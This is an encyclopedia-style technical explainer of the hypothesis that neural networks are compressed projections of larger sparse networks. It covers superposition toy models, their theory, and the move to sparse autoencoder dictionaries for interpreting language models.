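# The picture of a neural network as a compressed projection of a larger sparse network

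## What the picture says and where it came from

The picture of a neural network as a compressed projection of a larger sparse network is a hypothesis from mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to work out from a network's internal numbers how it arrives at its outputs. The hypothesis is that a trained network behaves like a noisy copy of an imagined, much wider network, in which each neuron stands for one property of the input and only a few neurons are active at any time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard put it forward in its current form in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The interest is partly practical, because someone who could list everything a model represents could also check claims that nothing in the model does a particular thing. Elhage and colleagues had safety claims of that kind in mind.

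### Neurons, directions and interference

A neural network computes in layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A layer's activation is the vector it produces for a given input. With m neurons, the activation is a point in an m-dimensional space with one axis per neuron.

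Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") contain the neurons. Both read from the residual stream, a running vector at each position, and add their results back into it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out how crowded this vector must be. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model the neurons already passed outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one. The stream's axes are also arbitrary, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to match, and get the same outputs. Anyone looking for meaning there has to look at directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of the coordinates.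 A single neuron's axis is the simplest example of a direction.

A feature is a property of the input that the model supposedly represents, such as a curve in an image or the fact that a text is in French. The simplest arrangement would be one neuron per feature, and image models partly have it. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle, but also a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights much harder to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for twenty-five possible connections.

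Superposition, the proposed cause, means representing more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose there are n features with values f₁ to fₙ, and each has a direction wᵢ of length one in a space of m dimensions. The activation is then the sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ.

To read feature j, a later layer can take the dot product of h with wⱼ. The result is fⱼ plus a term fᵢ(wᵢ·wⱼ) for every other feature i. These extra terms would vanish if all the directions were perpendicular, but a space of m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions. With more than m features, some of the extra terms remain. They are the interference, a false signal that one active feature causes in the readout of another.

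Sparsity means that few features are active on any one input. Its importance can be seen with three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readouts are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU sets the two false signals to zero. If the first two are active, each with value 1, the readouts are ½, ½ and −1, so the ReLU leaves the correct two features at half their true values. If all three are active with value 1, their contributions cancel, and the activation is the same as when no features are active.

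The non-linear step matters as much as the sparsity. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses two features stored in a single dimension. As the features grow rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all the variation in both, while every linear readout misses at least half of it.

Elhage and colleagues derived a bound on how many features can be recovered when each has a fixed chance of being active. Under this bound, the number grows only in proportion to the dimension of the space, by a factor that rises as features are active less often. Accounts of superposition often cite the number of almost perpendicular directions, which can grow exponentially with the dimension. That number overstates the capacity because, when the chance of being active is fixed, adding features also means that more are active at once.

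Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves establish superposition. If a two-neuron layer represents two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, but the features do not interfere because their directions are perpendicular. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition in terms of the directions. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder of a stated type must still be able to recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

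### The wider network and the definition of a feature

Elhage and colleagues hypothesised that the networks seen in practice are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". In this picture, the larger network has the same features as the trained one, but each feature has its own neuron, so features don't interfere with each other. The trained network is the larger one squeezed into fewer dimensions. Their evidence came from very small networks with artificial data, and they said it was very unclear how much of this would generalise to real networks.

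The picture depends on what counts as a "feature", which is hard to define. "Toy Models of Superposition" considers three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" is not. The second counts only properties that humans can understand, which would exclude, for example, a chemical structure that a protein-folding model had discovered and that nobody yet understood. The paper uses the third as its working definition: a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. It calls this definition slightly circular and treats it as tentative.

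The definition is circular because it assumes the wider network. If a feature is whatever has its own neuron in that network, then the network has one neuron per feature by definition. The word "reliably" still raises an empirical question, which is whether networks, as they grow, settle on the same properties and give each its own neuron. Nobody can check the definition directly on a given model, because a larger trained model may be in superposition too, and then its neurons are no better a guide to the features than those of the smaller one.

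### Ancestry

The mathematics is older than its application to trained networks. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) asked why cells in the visual cortex respond to short, oriented edges. They described each small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of elementary image patterns, called basis functions. An algorithm learned the patterns by minimising both the error in rebuilding the patch and a penalty for spreading the weights over many patterns. From photographs of natural scenes, it learned localised, oriented patterns much like those the cells prefer. On artificial images they had built from known sparse components, it recovered the components, even ones that were not perpendicular. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, then studied codes with more elements than the input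 has effective dimensions. In the neuroscience work, the neurons are the sparse code for the image, whereas interpretability researchers using the 2022 picture treat the neurons as the dense data and look for a sparse code underlying them.

A result from signal processing made it plausible that this kind of compression can preserve information. Candes and Tao (2004) proved in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* that one can reconstruct a sparse vector very accurately from a small number of random linear measurements. This is the founding idea of compressed sensing. It applies to neural networks only in part. Reconstruction requires solving an optimisation problem, which takes far more computation than one layer of a network can do, and it requires knowing which measurements were taken. A researcher studying a trained model has the activations but must also find the directions.

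The application to language began with single words. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the word embedding of "tie", the vector that represents the word in language software, is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for the garment, a drawn game and the act of tying. In their model of how text arises, each sense has a weight equal to its share of the word's occurrences. The senses cannot be recovered from one vector alone, because it can be written as such a sum in infinitely many ways. Arora, Li and colleagues therefore searched across all words for a shared set of about 2,000 directions, allowing each word only a few. A direction for clothing can then be used for "tie", "shoe" and "jacket". Later dictionaries of features also require few terms per item and a shared set of directions. However, the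 embedding of "tie" is a mixture because it averages over many contexts, and the result does not concern a network that computes.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues applied the idea to the neurons of a working model. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by their wheels and windows. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping it in one equally pure car neuron. They named this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. They also hoped that one might "unfold" such a network into one with pure features. Getting from there to the 2022 picture meant supposing that whole networks work this way, and that unfolding one would produce the larger network it simulates.

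### Five claims in one picture

The picture joins five claims, and a network could satisfy some of them without the others.

1. There is a definite list of features. Any set of directions that spans the space can describe every activation without loss, so this claim says something only if one list is the model's own and the rest are mixtures of it. The hope of enumerating what a model represents depends on it.

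2. Each feature has one direction, and the activation extends further along that direction as the feature gets stronger. Whether this holds depends on which list one starts from. Researchers had trained a model to predict moves in the board game Othello, and simple linear readouts failed to recover which squares were black and which white. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published alongside their paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reports that linear readouts succeed once one asks for "my colour" and "the opponent's colour". Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, had suggested beforehand that a different set of features might be linear, which makes this a real success for the claim. It also shows how hard the claim is to refute, since a failure can always be blamed on the list.

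3. Few features are active at once, so a search for sparse codes will find them. The first half is easy to believe of language: Elhage and colleagues observe that a model may know of people whose names turn up less than once in a million tokens (words or pieces of words). The second half needs a further assumption. A search rewards whichever directions rebuild the activations with the fewest active terms, and those need not be the directions that the model uses.

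4. What remains is noise. In the equation above the features account for the whole activation, and noise enters only as interference when a later layer reads them. A dictionary fitted to a real model leaves a reconstruction error, a part of the activation that it fails to rebuild. If the picture is right, this error should contain only features that the dictionary is still too small to hold, together with noise that has no structure of its own. In the notation of Shi and colleagues the leftover term stands for "unmodeled structure or noise", which leaves both possibilities open.

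5. The small network carries out the large one's computation as well as storing its values. Storage without computation is perfectly coherent. Some neuroscientists suspect that brain areas compute with sparse codes and compress them only to send them along a limited number of nerve fibres. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network that calculates absolute values for more features than it has neurons, and took this as a sign that computation can happen in the compressed form too. Without this claim the trained network would be a compressed record of features, and the talk of simulating another network would be out of place.

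Researchers differ over how literally to take this picture. On the literal reading, all five claims are true of trained networks, and a good enough method would recover the neurons of the wider network. On a second reading, the sparse directions are a convenient description that researchers choose because it helps them predict or steer a model, and they need not match any one list of features inside it. On a third reading, the model does have parts of its own, but sparse single directions are the wrong units for describing them. Elhage and colleagues claimed the literal reading for their toy models, where sparse structure is the "ground truth" and not just a useful interpretation after the fact. They could claim this because they had chosen the features themselves, whereas nobody has a list of a language model's features to check against.

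## The literal view: a small network can simulate a larger sparse one

Nobody can check the literal reading directly on a language model without a list of the model's features. Elhage and colleagues therefore made up the activations of an ideal wide network, trained a narrow network to store and reconstruct them, and examined the trained weights.

### Storing many features in few dimensions

The toy model begins with a list of n numbers, x, in which each number is the activation of one neuron in the ideal wide network. Each number is therefore one feature by construction. A feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. When S is 0.95, for example, a feature is active on one input in twenty. A matrix W squeezes x into a shorter vector h = Wx with m entries. The columns of W are the feature directions w₁ to wₙ. To read the features back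 out, the toy model takes the dot product of h with each direction, adds a bias and applies a ReLU:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Training adjusts W and b to bring x′ close to x. The loss is the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)² over all features, where the importance Iᵢ determines how much an error on feature i counts. Importance represents how much a property matters to a given task. For example, floppy ears matter more than some other properties to a classifier of dog breeds.

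The basic experiment by Elhage and colleagues used a network with 20 features and five dimensions, with importance falling by 30 per cent from each feature to the next. When all features were always active, the network gave the five most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the other fifteen, using the bias to supply their average values. As the features became sparser, the network represented more of them by putting two on the same axis in exactly opposite directions, an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues call an antipodal pair. The less important features were the first to share a dimension. At high sparsity, every feature that the network represented was in superposition, and more crowded arrangements replaced the pairs. The results were similar for a network with 80 features and 20 dimensions, in which each feature was 10 per cent less important than the one before.

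*The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a later replication, reports 16 or 17 features in five dimensions and 41 to 46 in twenty, or roughly two to four per dimension. In five dimensions, the average overlap between two represented features, measured as the absolute cosine of the angle between them, was 0.33. That is much more overlap than between the "almost perpendicular" directions that accounts of superposition usually describe.

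Elhage and colleagues also trained a control without the ReLU. This linear network kept the m most important features and discarded the rest, whatever the sparsity. Its loss explains why. For a linear network with simple random inputs, it is proportional to

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)².

The sum on the left falls as the network represents more features, and the sum on the right, the interference, rises as their directions overlap. In a linear network, the interference always outweighs the gain from an extra feature once the network has used all its dimensions. A ReLU can remove some of this interference. If only feature i is active, with value 1, the penalty for the false signal in feature j becomes Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)². With no bias, this penalty is zero when the two directions point away from each other, and a slightly negative bias removes small positive signals as well. Interference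 between such features causes errors only when two or more are active together, and as sparsity rises, inputs with several active features become rare much faster than inputs with only one.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work the smallest case by hand for features that are either on or off. The arithmetic below instead uses values between 0 and 1, as in the toy model, and is not taken from a paper.

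Suppose the narrow network has a single dimension, in which it stores h = x₁ − x₂. It reads the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is active. When only one feature is active, both readouts are exact. When both are active, say with values 0.8 and 0.3, h is 0.5 and the readouts are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3. In general, each readout has an error equal to the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two uniform random numbers averages 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so the expected squared error summed over the two readouts is p²/3.

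The alternative is to give the dimension to one feature and always guess the mean, p/2, for the other. The error is then the variance of the neglected feature, p/3 − p²/4.

| Chance p that a feature is active | Error when both share the dimension | Error when one has it to itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.213 | 0.107 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.016 |
| 0.005 | 0.000008 | 0.0017 |

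The two errors are equal at p = 4/7, and above that point sharing no longer reduces the error. At p = 0.05, sharing cuts the error by a factor of about 19.

The saving depends entirely on the ReLU. Suppose h is any mixture ax₁ + cx₂ and the readout is the best possible linear formula. The readout recovers a²/(a² + c²) of the variance of x₁ and c²/(a² + c²) of the variance of x₂. These shares always add up to one, so no linear readout can recover more than half the variance of both features at once. With the ReLU and p = 0.05, the network recovers about 97 per cent of each feature's variance. A researcher who tests for a feature with a linear readout could therefore get a poor score even when the network stores that feature quite well.

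### Sharp transitions, and a way of sharing that loses the features

Elhage and colleagues mapped the same two-feature case by training networks. They varied the importance of one feature from a tenth to ten times that of the other, varied p from 1 down to 0.01, and trained ten networks at each setting. That feature either had no direction, shared the dimension with the other, or had it to itself, and the changes between these outcomes looked abrupt. They supported this by calculating the loss of three fixed arrangements (keep one feature, keep the other, or store the difference). The loss curves cross, so the best arrangement jumps from one to another.

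Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with the work of Elhage and colleagues, solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without a bias. He found that some of the changes were smooth, and that the original comparison had left out one arrangement. When features are common and both are important, the network can give them nearly the same direction, with weights of about 1/√2, and so store their sum. Estimating each feature as half the sum gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, exactly the same as dropping one feature and outputting its mean. A network without a bias cannot output the mean of a dropped feature, so dropping one gives a loss of p/3, which is higher than the loss from merging the two.

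Merged features share a dimension, but nobody can recover them separately from it. This matters for how one counts superposition. Elhage and colleagues measure the fraction of a dimension that a feature gets by

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, a member of an antipodal pair ½, a corner of a triangle ⅔ and a corner of a pentagon ⅖. When they trained a network on 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at fractions like these, as if the features had arranged themselves into regular solids. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometry was partly a quirk of the toy model. But a merged pair also scores ½, so the score alone does not separate features that the network has stored from features that it has blurred together.

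The ambiguity affects how to read a more recent sweep, in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026). In its control, where the network had as many dimensions as features, no feature shared a dimension at any of seven levels of sparsity. With twice as many features as dimensions, 74 per cent of the features shared at S = 0.3. Some of this sharing may be merging, because each feature is active 70 per cent of the time at that setting, above the 4/7 at which antipodal pairs no longer help in the two-feature case. With four or eight times as many features as dimensions, sharing began only near S = 0.6. The measure can also fail to count features that the network represents. At S = 0.99, with 160 features in 20 dimensions, every feature scored about 0.08, below the cut-off for counting as represented, although the network's reconstruction loss was low.

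### What later theory adds

The 2022 experiments showed that sparse features share dimensions in small toy networks, but not how the effect depends on network size. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, used the same toy model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on an average input. In narrow networks, some features had directions of ordinary length and others had directions of almost zero length, even though the features were statistically identical. Wider networks represented a growing share of the features until, at a critical width, every feature had a direction. The narrow networks were also in superposition, since they always represented more features than they had dimensions.

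In their theory, which the experiments support, the critical width grows in proportion to k log(n/k), where k is the average number of active features. With 10,000 features and 50 active, this expression is about 265, although the theory doesn't determine a constant factor of order one. The same expression appears in compressed sensing as the number of measurements sufficient to recover a sparse vector. Above the critical width, the error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the width. Below it, extra width helps much less, because most of the error comes from features that the network doesn't represent at all. When Guo and colleagues let some features occur more often than others, following a power law, representing every feature required a wider network, and narrower networks tended to leave out the rarest features.

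This result limits how far the literal view applies. A network below its critical width simulates only part of the wider network, and the missing neurons are mainly those for rare properties. In language, those properties would include the obscure people and specialised facts that make the assumption of sparsity plausible.

Shi and colleagues describe a 2022 analysis by Scherlis and colleagues of a toy model with a simpler, quadratic loss. In that model, whether features can share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, which is related to sparsity but not the same. For a feature with mean zero, kurtosis is the average fourth power of its value divided by the square of its average square. If it exceeds 3, the value for a bell curve, features of middling importance can share dimensions. Otherwise each feature gets a whole dimension or none. A feature that is active with probability p, taking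 the values 1 and −1 with equal chance when active and 0 otherwise, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so it passes the threshold when p is below one third. Other distributions pass it at other levels of sparsity.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove bounds on how much sharing can gain in a near relative of the toy model. This model has no bias, its features are equally important and take positive and negative values symmetrically, and an odd power such as the cube replaces the ReLU. The cube has a similar filtering effect, leaving a signal of 1 unchanged and shrinking a false signal of 0.3 to 0.027. They measure the gain as the reduction in squared error compared with always answering zero. In a space of d dimensions, the best linear network and the best network without sharing both gain an amount proportional to pd.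 With the cube and sharing, the gain is proportional to pd³, provided that there are more than d³ features and p is at most about 1/d³. In ten dimensions, the limit on p means that a feature is active on at most about one input in a thousand, and the gain is then roughly a hundred times larger with sharing, up to constants that the proof does not determine. For more common features, the upper and lower bounds no longer match. The cubic growth is compatible with the linear bound on capacity given earlier, because that bound holds p fixed and here p shrinks as d grows.

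### Computing in the compressed form

These results all concern storage. The first evidence that the small network also carries out the large one's computation came from an experiment in which Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compute the absolute values of features ranging from −1 to 1. A ReLU layer can do this exactly with two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a network with three features and six neurons learned this solution. They then trained networks with 100 features and only 40 neurons, which is enough to compute the absolute values of 20 features exactly.

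When features were active at least 30 per cent of the time, each neuron handled a single feature. At 10 per cent, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 3 per cent, a small number were highly polysemantic and handled the low-importance features. At 0.1 per cent, every neuron was highly polysemantic. The task requires the ReLU in the middle layer, so the shared neurons must have been computing as well as passing values along.

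Elhage and colleagues traced how this worked in a lightly shared network and found that training had produced a small error-correcting mechanism. One neuron served two features, a and b, with unequal weights. It computed something like ReLU(2a − b/2), and the next layer multiplied its output by ½ for feature a and by 2 for feature b. If a is 1 and b is 0, the neuron contributes the correct 1 to the answer for a, but a false signal of 4 to the answer for b. If a is 0 and b is −1, it contributes the correct 1 to b and a false signal of only ¼ to a. With equal weights, the false signal would be 1 in both cases, so the unequal weights reduce the error in a but increase the error in b. A second neuron then makes the answer for b negative in the cases where a would disturb it, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero.

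The experiment is only weak evidence for the claim about computation. Each absolute value depends on a single feature, so the network never has to combine features, which is most of what a wide network would be expected to do. The inputs also arrived uncompressed, with one entry per feature. And importance fell by 20 per cent from each feature to the next, so the first 20 features carried about 99 per cent of the total importance, and a network could have ignored the other 80 and given up very little. Elhage and colleagues note that they could not use the loss to measure how much extra computation sharing had made possible, because changing the sparsity changes the task. Theorists later proved width bounds that address how many functions a narrow layer can compute in this way.

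### From the toys to trained networks

The strongest argument for taking the picture literally is that the toy models use only a matrix, a ReLU and ordinary training by gradient descent, all of which real networks have too. Superposition appears in them without being rewarded directly, because it lowers the error whenever features outnumber dimensions and are rare enough. Both conditions seem likely to hold for language. The findings are also robust, since researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of the main plots soon after seeing the results.

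The toy models also reproduce some peculiarities of neurons in real networks. In the absolute-value networks, clean and polysemantic neurons occur in the same layer. Many neurons respond strongly to one main feature and weakly to a few others, much as neurons in language models often look interpretable if one examines only their strongest responses. But polysemantic neurons can have other causes, which weakens this resemblance as evidence. Shi and colleagues discuss work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though the network had room for every feature. By chance, the random starting weights had linked several features most strongly to the same neuron, and training never separated them.

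The main gap is in the toy models' assumptions. Elhage and colleagues supplied the wide network's activations themselves and used a loss that rewarded reconstructing every one of them. The experiments therefore show what training does if the input is a list of sparse features and the task rewards each feature separately. They cannot show that text has this structure, or that next-token prediction rewards features separately.

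The literal view also assumes that features are independent, and Elhage and colleagues tested what happens when they aren't. When two features always occurred together and the small network had room for only one, it stored their sum and dropped their difference. Someone who studied its activations would have found one feature where the wide network that generated the data had two. Real properties are often correlated, so this could be common.

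Elhage and colleagues had doubts about how well their results would generalise, but they expected real networks to show superposition and a mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. They were much less sure that the geometry would carry over.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) measure the wider network by estimating how many "virtual neurons" a layer simulates. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds the layer's activations from a few active units, called latents, out of many. They then compute each latent's share of the total activation, take the entropy of these shares, and raise e to that power. A hundred latents with equal shares count as a hundred virtual neurons. On toy models the estimate correlated at 0.94 with the known amount of superposition. Rare features add almost nothing to the estimate, so it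 is not a plain count of features. For example, two latents with shares of 99 and 1 per cent count as 1.06 virtual neurons.

Bereska and colleagues used this measure to test a prediction about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. In toy models, interference lets an attacker disturb one feature through many others, and Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. If superposition also causes this vulnerability in real networks, training them to resist such attacks should reduce the number of virtual neurons. Bereska and colleagues found that this training did reduce the number in image classifiers when the task was hard or the network was small. When the task was easy and the network had capacity to spare, the number could go up while the network became more robust.

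## How the picture led to overcomplete dictionaries

If a layer's activation is a compressed list of feature values, a researcher who wants to interpret the model has to recover the list. In the toy model's notation, the researcher observes the short vector h = Wx and wants the longer vector x. A dictionary is a set of directions, together with a way of writing each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. If the picture is taken literally, the dictionary needs one direction per feature, so it is overcomplete, meaning that it has more directions than the layer has dimensions.

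### Why sparsity makes recovery possible

With more directions than dimensions, many different lists of feature values produce the same activation. For example, the three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane add up to zero, so adding the same amount t to all three feature values leaves the activation unchanged. An activation equal to the first direction could come from the values (1, 0, 0), (1.5, 0.5, 0.5), or any other (1 + t, t, t). If no value is negative and most are zero, the values must be (1, 0, 0). The values can't be recovered when too many features are active, as when all three have the value 1 and cancel out.

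This example takes the directions as given, but in a trained model they are unknown too. Elhage and colleagues describe the full problem as splitting a known matrix H, which holds the activations with one row per input, into two unknown ones. The researcher looks for a sparse matrix A of feature values and a matrix B of directions whose product is close to H. This is sparse coding, also called dictionary learning, which Olshausen and Field had applied to patches of photographs. Because directions in superposition overlap, removing one from the activations also removes part of the others, so the researcher has to find them all together. Without superposition, the researcher could find and remove them one at a time.

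### What a complete list would allow

Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of features for a safety argument. They wanted to be confident, for example, that a model would never deliberately deceive anyone, which nobody knew how to show. A complete list would allow claims about all the features at once, such as the claim that no feature for deception takes part in certain circuits, the groups of connected features that carry out particular computations. It might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for. It would not show that a model has no features for deception, because any model that represents the world well has to represent bad behaviour too. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, call this hope for a safety argument "enumerative safety" and describe it as an ambitious dream.

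Simpler checks are unreliable under superposition. Checking whether a new activation points in a similar direction to activations from known deceptive text can raise false alarms, because the directions of unrelated features can overlap. Listing the features that matter for one narrow kind of text is not enough either, because the safety claim has to cover every input, including inputs unlike the training data.

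The argument therefore depends on the list of features being complete. An incomplete list can show that a model represents something, but it cannot rule out that an unlisted feature causes the harm. Even a complete list is not enough, because a claim about circuits also requires knowing how the features connect.

### Three ways out

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to get such a list: train a network that has no superposition, find an overcomplete set of directions in an ordinary network after training, or combine the two.

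In a network without superposition, each feature could have its own neuron, and listing the neurons would list the features. In the toy models, adding an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the hidden activations' absolute values, was enough to remove superposition, although the loss rose. Elhage and colleagues expected a large drop in performance for a language model with a fixed number of neurons, but pointed out that the real constraint is computation. A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks on each input, so it can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation and may need less superposition. Even if a model without superposition were uncompetitive, researchers could have used its neurons as a list of true features against which to check other methods.

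Finding the directions after training doesn't affect the model's performance, but Elhage and colleagues listed four difficulties. Nobody knows how many directions to look for. The directions are not visible parts of the network as neurons are, which adds a step between the dictionary and the computation. The engineering is also daunting, because for a large model H might have millions of columns and billions of rows, and the dictionary might need a thousand times as many entries as the layer has neurons. Finally, interference pushes the network away from overlapping directions during training, but a researcher who starts after training has to accept whatever overlap is already there.

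If training has found the amount of superposition that minimises the loss, the loss curve is flat at that point, so slightly reducing superposition would barely increase the loss. Researchers could therefore combine the two approaches by removing some of the overlap before searching for directions.

### Why the first route failed

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports that the Anthropic team tried all three approaches and gave up on the first, making models without superposition. They had expected such models to perform badly but to have monosemantic neurons. They trained models for sparse activations, in the extreme case allowing only one neuron in the layer to be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

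They explain the result with a model that has a single neuron, which either fires or does not. The data contain four features, A to D, which never occur together, and each determines a different next token. The loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. Suppose the features are equally common and the neuron fires only on A. The model then predicts perfectly when A occurs, but in the other three quarters of cases it has to divide the probability equally among three tokens, so the loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on either A or B, two equally likely tokens remain in every case, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, which stores only "A or B", much like the merged pair in the two-feature toy model.

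Bricken and colleagues concluded that language models will generally represent more features ambiguously rather than fewer features cleanly. Their argument depends on the loss function. Scoring the same predictions by squared error gives a loss of ½ for both arrangements, so training would not favor either. Bricken and colleagues likewise note that models trained on squared error may do equally well with clean and polysemantic neurons. This mattered because the method they used next fits its dictionary by squared error.

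The example also depends on a shortage of neurons. With three neurons, of which at most one fires, the model could tell all four features apart and bring the loss to zero. The example therefore does not rule out that a sufficiently large network would give every feature its own neuron, as the 2022 definition requires. But it suggests that neurons become clean only once the network has room for nearly all the useful features, and nobody knows how many neurons that would take for language. An earlier Anthropic experiment tried a milder change to the architecture and ran into similar trouble. It used an activation function called SoLU, meant to align features with neurons, which appeared to make some neurons easier to interpret and others harder.

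### The sparse autoencoder

That left the search for directions after training. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), as Lee Sharkey and colleagues had done in an earlier interim report. An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation h into a longer vector z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild h from z:

z = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_d z + b.

The entries of z are the values of the latents. Column i of the decoder matrix W_d is the direction of latent i, and b and c are learned biases. The number of latents is the dictionary width, which the researcher chooses. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average, over many activations, of

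|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ).

The squared term is the reconstruction error, and the sum is an L1 penalty that favours sparse codes. In the example with three directions, every list of the form (1 + t, t, t) rebuilds the activation perfectly, with a penalty of λ(1 + 3t). The values can't be negative, so the penalty is lowest at t = 0, which gives the sparse code (1, 0, 0). Bricken and colleagues also fixed the length of each column of W_d at one. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser, by halving the latents' values and doubling the lengths of their directions.

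These equations reverse the order of the toy model's two steps. The SAE first applies a readout to h and then compresses the result. The picture is built into this design, so the SAE represents any activations as sparse sums of directions, whether or not the model formed them that way.

The toy model uses the same matrix for both steps, while Bricken and colleagues let the encoder and decoder learn separate ones. Latents with similar meanings had similar decoder directions, but their encoder directions were further apart, which helped keep each latent from activating on the others' inputs. Neel Nanda, who replicated the main results on another one-layer model, found that the cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions was typically only about 0.5.

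Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful sparse coding algorithms but preferred the SAE, partly because it could handle billions of activations. They were also concerned that a stronger algorithm might recover information that is present in the activations but that the model can't use. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, and a layer of a neural network certainly doesn't do it. An SAE's encoder is a matrix followed by a ReLU, as in an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at reading features out of superposition. This precaution is sensible, but it only limits what the SAE can find and doesn't ensure that later layers read the same directions.

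Bricken and colleagues had no satisfactory measure of whether an SAE was working. They hoped that the best dictionary would be the one that gave the shortest total description of the data, but description length did not generally track how interpretable the latents looked. Instead, they inspected latents by hand, measured how often latents were active, checked the reconstruction error, and ran tests with toy models. Some latents also died during training, meaning that they stopped responding to any input. At set intervals, the researchers reset these latents to point towards activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

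### The first dictionaries

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models whose streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. To score each latent's interpretability automatically, they had GPT-4 describe the latent from passages where it was active, then had GPT-3.5 use the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. On average, latents scored higher than the stream's own coordinates, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis. The advantage was large in early layers but had almost disappeared by the last layer. The scores were also modest. For example, the first five latents in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

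Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents affected the model's output. They used sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran the model on a version with a different name in place of Bob, then copied the values of selected latents from that run into the original one. They needed to copy fewer latents than PCA components to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the altered sentence. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. However, the dictionaries lost much of the information in the activations. Replacing the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, from 25 to 40.

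Bricken and colleagues studied a smaller model in more detail. They trained a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons on 100 billion tokens, then fitted dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents to 8 billion of the MLP layer's activations. They focused on a dictionary with 4,096 latents and excluded about 460 of them that were dead or almost never active.

One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing the latent at a high value made the model produce Arabic script. The SAE was trained only on the activations, not on their effect on the output, so these results were an independent check on the interpretation.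 No neuron responded to Arabic script in the same way. When Bricken and colleagues searched the 20 strongest examples for every neuron, they found Arabic script only once.

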